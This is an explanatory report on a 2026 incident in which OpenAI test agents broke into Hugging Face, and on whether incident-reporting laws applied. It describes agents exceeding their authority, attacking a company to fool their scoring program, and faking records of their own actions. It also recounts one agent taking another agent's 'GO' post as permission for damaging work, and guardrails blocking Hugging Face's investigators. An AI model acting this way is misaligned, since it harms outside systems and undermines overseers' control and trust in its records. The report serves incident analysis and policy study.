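Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Claude Mythos 5 showed a similar mismatch between what it recognised and what it did when researchers replayed its attack on a software maintainer.

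According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

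One exchange is particularly hard to classify. According to OpenAI, an agent paused because its next step would damage a real company's systems without permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The message would look like a prompt injection if a human stranger had written it, but it came from another of OpenAI's agents. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

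METR's investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information, although they say no unexplained redaction affected their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope, so they can't confirm the company's account of who missed the earlier warnings.

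### One event under several names

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the system used, but suggested that someone had jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. That was a reasonable guess, and the immediate remedies didn't depend on it. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

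The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, also calls the event an AI security incident. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". By November, a spokesperson was describing OpenAI's work on "misaligned model activity".

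These names partly reflect each organisation's position in the incident. By Lin and colleagues' test of intent, the same actions were a security failure at Hugging Face, which was under attack, but at least initially a safety failure at OpenAI, where nobody had hijacked the models or ordered the break-in. The classification is more consistent under Li and Zhao's test, because the agents exceeded the authority OpenAI had granted them and had none from Hugging Face.

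Even that test must be applied carefully to the first message board. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential to install software packages, and in May they used it to leave notes without exploiting any flaw. The credential permitted this, but OpenAI hadn't intended it. A security team that looked only for stolen or forged credentials might have seen nothing wrong.

### Did anyone have to report it?

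Incident laws set their own tests, and the table applies three of them to the known facts. SB 53 is California's frontier AI law, and the federal law is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which covers government agencies.

| Law | Its test | Does the intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
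| SB 53 | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Reported harm is far too small |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | Control was lost, but no reported injury |
| SB 53 | A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | None reported |
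| EU AI Act | "Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if personal data was involved |
| EU AI Act | "Serious harm to property or the environment" | Doubtful |
| Federal law | Something that jeopardises data or systems "without lawful authority" | Yes in substance, but the law doesn't cover these companies' own systems |
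| Federal law | A violation of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies | Probably, with the same limit |

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, that the event would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. That seems right for three of California's four tests. The law treats loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt.

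The fourth test is a closer call than Bailey's commentary suggests. A model must use deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Bailey wrote a month before OpenAI and METR published details relevant to all three requirements.

On the first part, METR found that agents researched ways to fake or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also says that agents were trying to fool automated graders, and that it saw little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. But the legal test is whether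 a model used deception to subvert monitoring, so a failed attempt could still count, and a court might treat an automated grader as part of a developer's monitoring.

On the second part, OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. That favours reporting.

The third part is the hardest to meet. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The intrusion caused nothing close to that much harm, but what matters here is what it showed about future risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. A state lawyer could quote that phrase, and OpenAI could reply that the models ran without its normal safeguards. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the company had to report, and that ambiguity is a flaw in a rule with a 15-day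 deadline.

The EU's definition doesn't require an injury, but the Act may not cover this incident for other reasons. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the damage was never meant to be marketed, although the Commission dates a developer's duties from the start of a model's main training. The voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the incident better. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and specifically mentions cyberattacks.

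Hugging Face could have had a separate duty under the GDPR. A company that discovers a breach of personal data, whatever caused it, must generally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

The American federal definition matches the break-in most easily, because the agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the definition doesn't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The first message board is closer to such a case, and a government agency that hosted one might need an acceptable-use policy covering what its agents may write to one another.

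Criminal law is a worse fit. The main federal hacking statute punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". A court can't convict an AI agent, and nothing in the published reports suggests that an OpenAI employee wanted the agent to attack Hugging Face.

### The laws that officials used

State officials turned mainly to laws that apply whether an event is a safety or a security incident. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition asked OpenAI to preserve its records and said the company might have broken state and federal law, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*).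 Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August.

California opened its own investigation in September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) refers to "incidents" in the plural and to monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

The federal inquiry also relies on consumer protection. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was expanding a probe of OpenAI and other developers. According to CBS News, the commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

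California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that talk of "rogue" AI distracts from the company's decisions. Singhal makes a similar criticism of the way SB 53 describes incidents.

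The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the state would have to prove a breach of that law's narrower duties. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter.

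OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The case was less than three weeks old on 6 December, so these allegations remain untested.

The California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI disagree about who discovered the connection. The Office says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies then compared evidence. California's version would mean that OpenAI's monitoring failed completely, while OpenAI's would mean that it worked, but a week late and only after the agents had turned back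 to OpenAI's own network.

A dispute over incident counts also shows why definitions matter. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers when it called for independent investigations of the worst ones. Dempsey mentions an account of tens of thousands of incidents across the industry. These counts cover different companies and periods, so they don't contradict one another. But without a shared definition, nobody can tell whether a company that reports 27 incidents is more careful than one that reports 2,000 or just counts fewer kinds of events as incidents.

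Consumer protection law avoids some of this difficulty because a state can compare what a company promised with what it did, without proving that anyone was injured or deciding whether the cause was misalignment or weak security. But a developer reading the complaint would learn only that its public claims must be true, which wouldn't help it decide when to stop a test.

### Which side can claim the case?

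People who want to separate the problems can point out that nothing the models wrote for a reader harmed anyone. A content test would have given little indication of whether these agents would stay inside a sandbox. OpenAI's commercial filters would probably have flagged the hacking tasks, but the company had removed the filters because it wanted to measure hacking.

Content safeguards did affect the response, but this also supports this side's argument. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, as Li and Zhao would predict.

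The failed July repair is also a reason to treat the problems separately. Security engineers fixed the software, but the agents kept the habits they had learned in training. Changing those habits takes different methods, such as rewarding a model for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI now plans to do.

The other side can point to the six weeks before the break-in as evidence. Someone at OpenAI had seen both the message board and the internet access in late May. The security leaders who dealt with the damaged service in July didn't understand what the agents' behaviour meant for alignment or containment, and testing resumed within days. A shared incident process might have brought those observations to someone with the authority to stop the testing.

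OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", so it is adding misalignment to its central incident plan, with rules about what staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can stop or restart a run. When a severe alert arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

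The record supports managing incidents jointly more strongly than it supports merging the teams, because of what happened on 27 June. The responders advised against stopping the run even though they already had evidence of the message board and the network activity. Another report might not have helped. They may have needed an alignment specialist to explain why agents that secretly cooperate are dangerous even in a hacking test. OpenAI's plan keeps such specialists and requires them to work with the security team, which is close to what Xiangyu Qi and colleagues recommended in 2024.

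This is one incident, though, and most of the evidence about the warnings comes from OpenAI, which is defending itself in court. OpenAI describes the team that saw the activity in May only as "an internal team". The case for a joint process would be strong if that team worked in alignment, but if it worked in security, the failure might have been ordinary poor communication within one department. California's lawsuit could settle the question by forcing OpenAI to produce its staff's messages from May to July.
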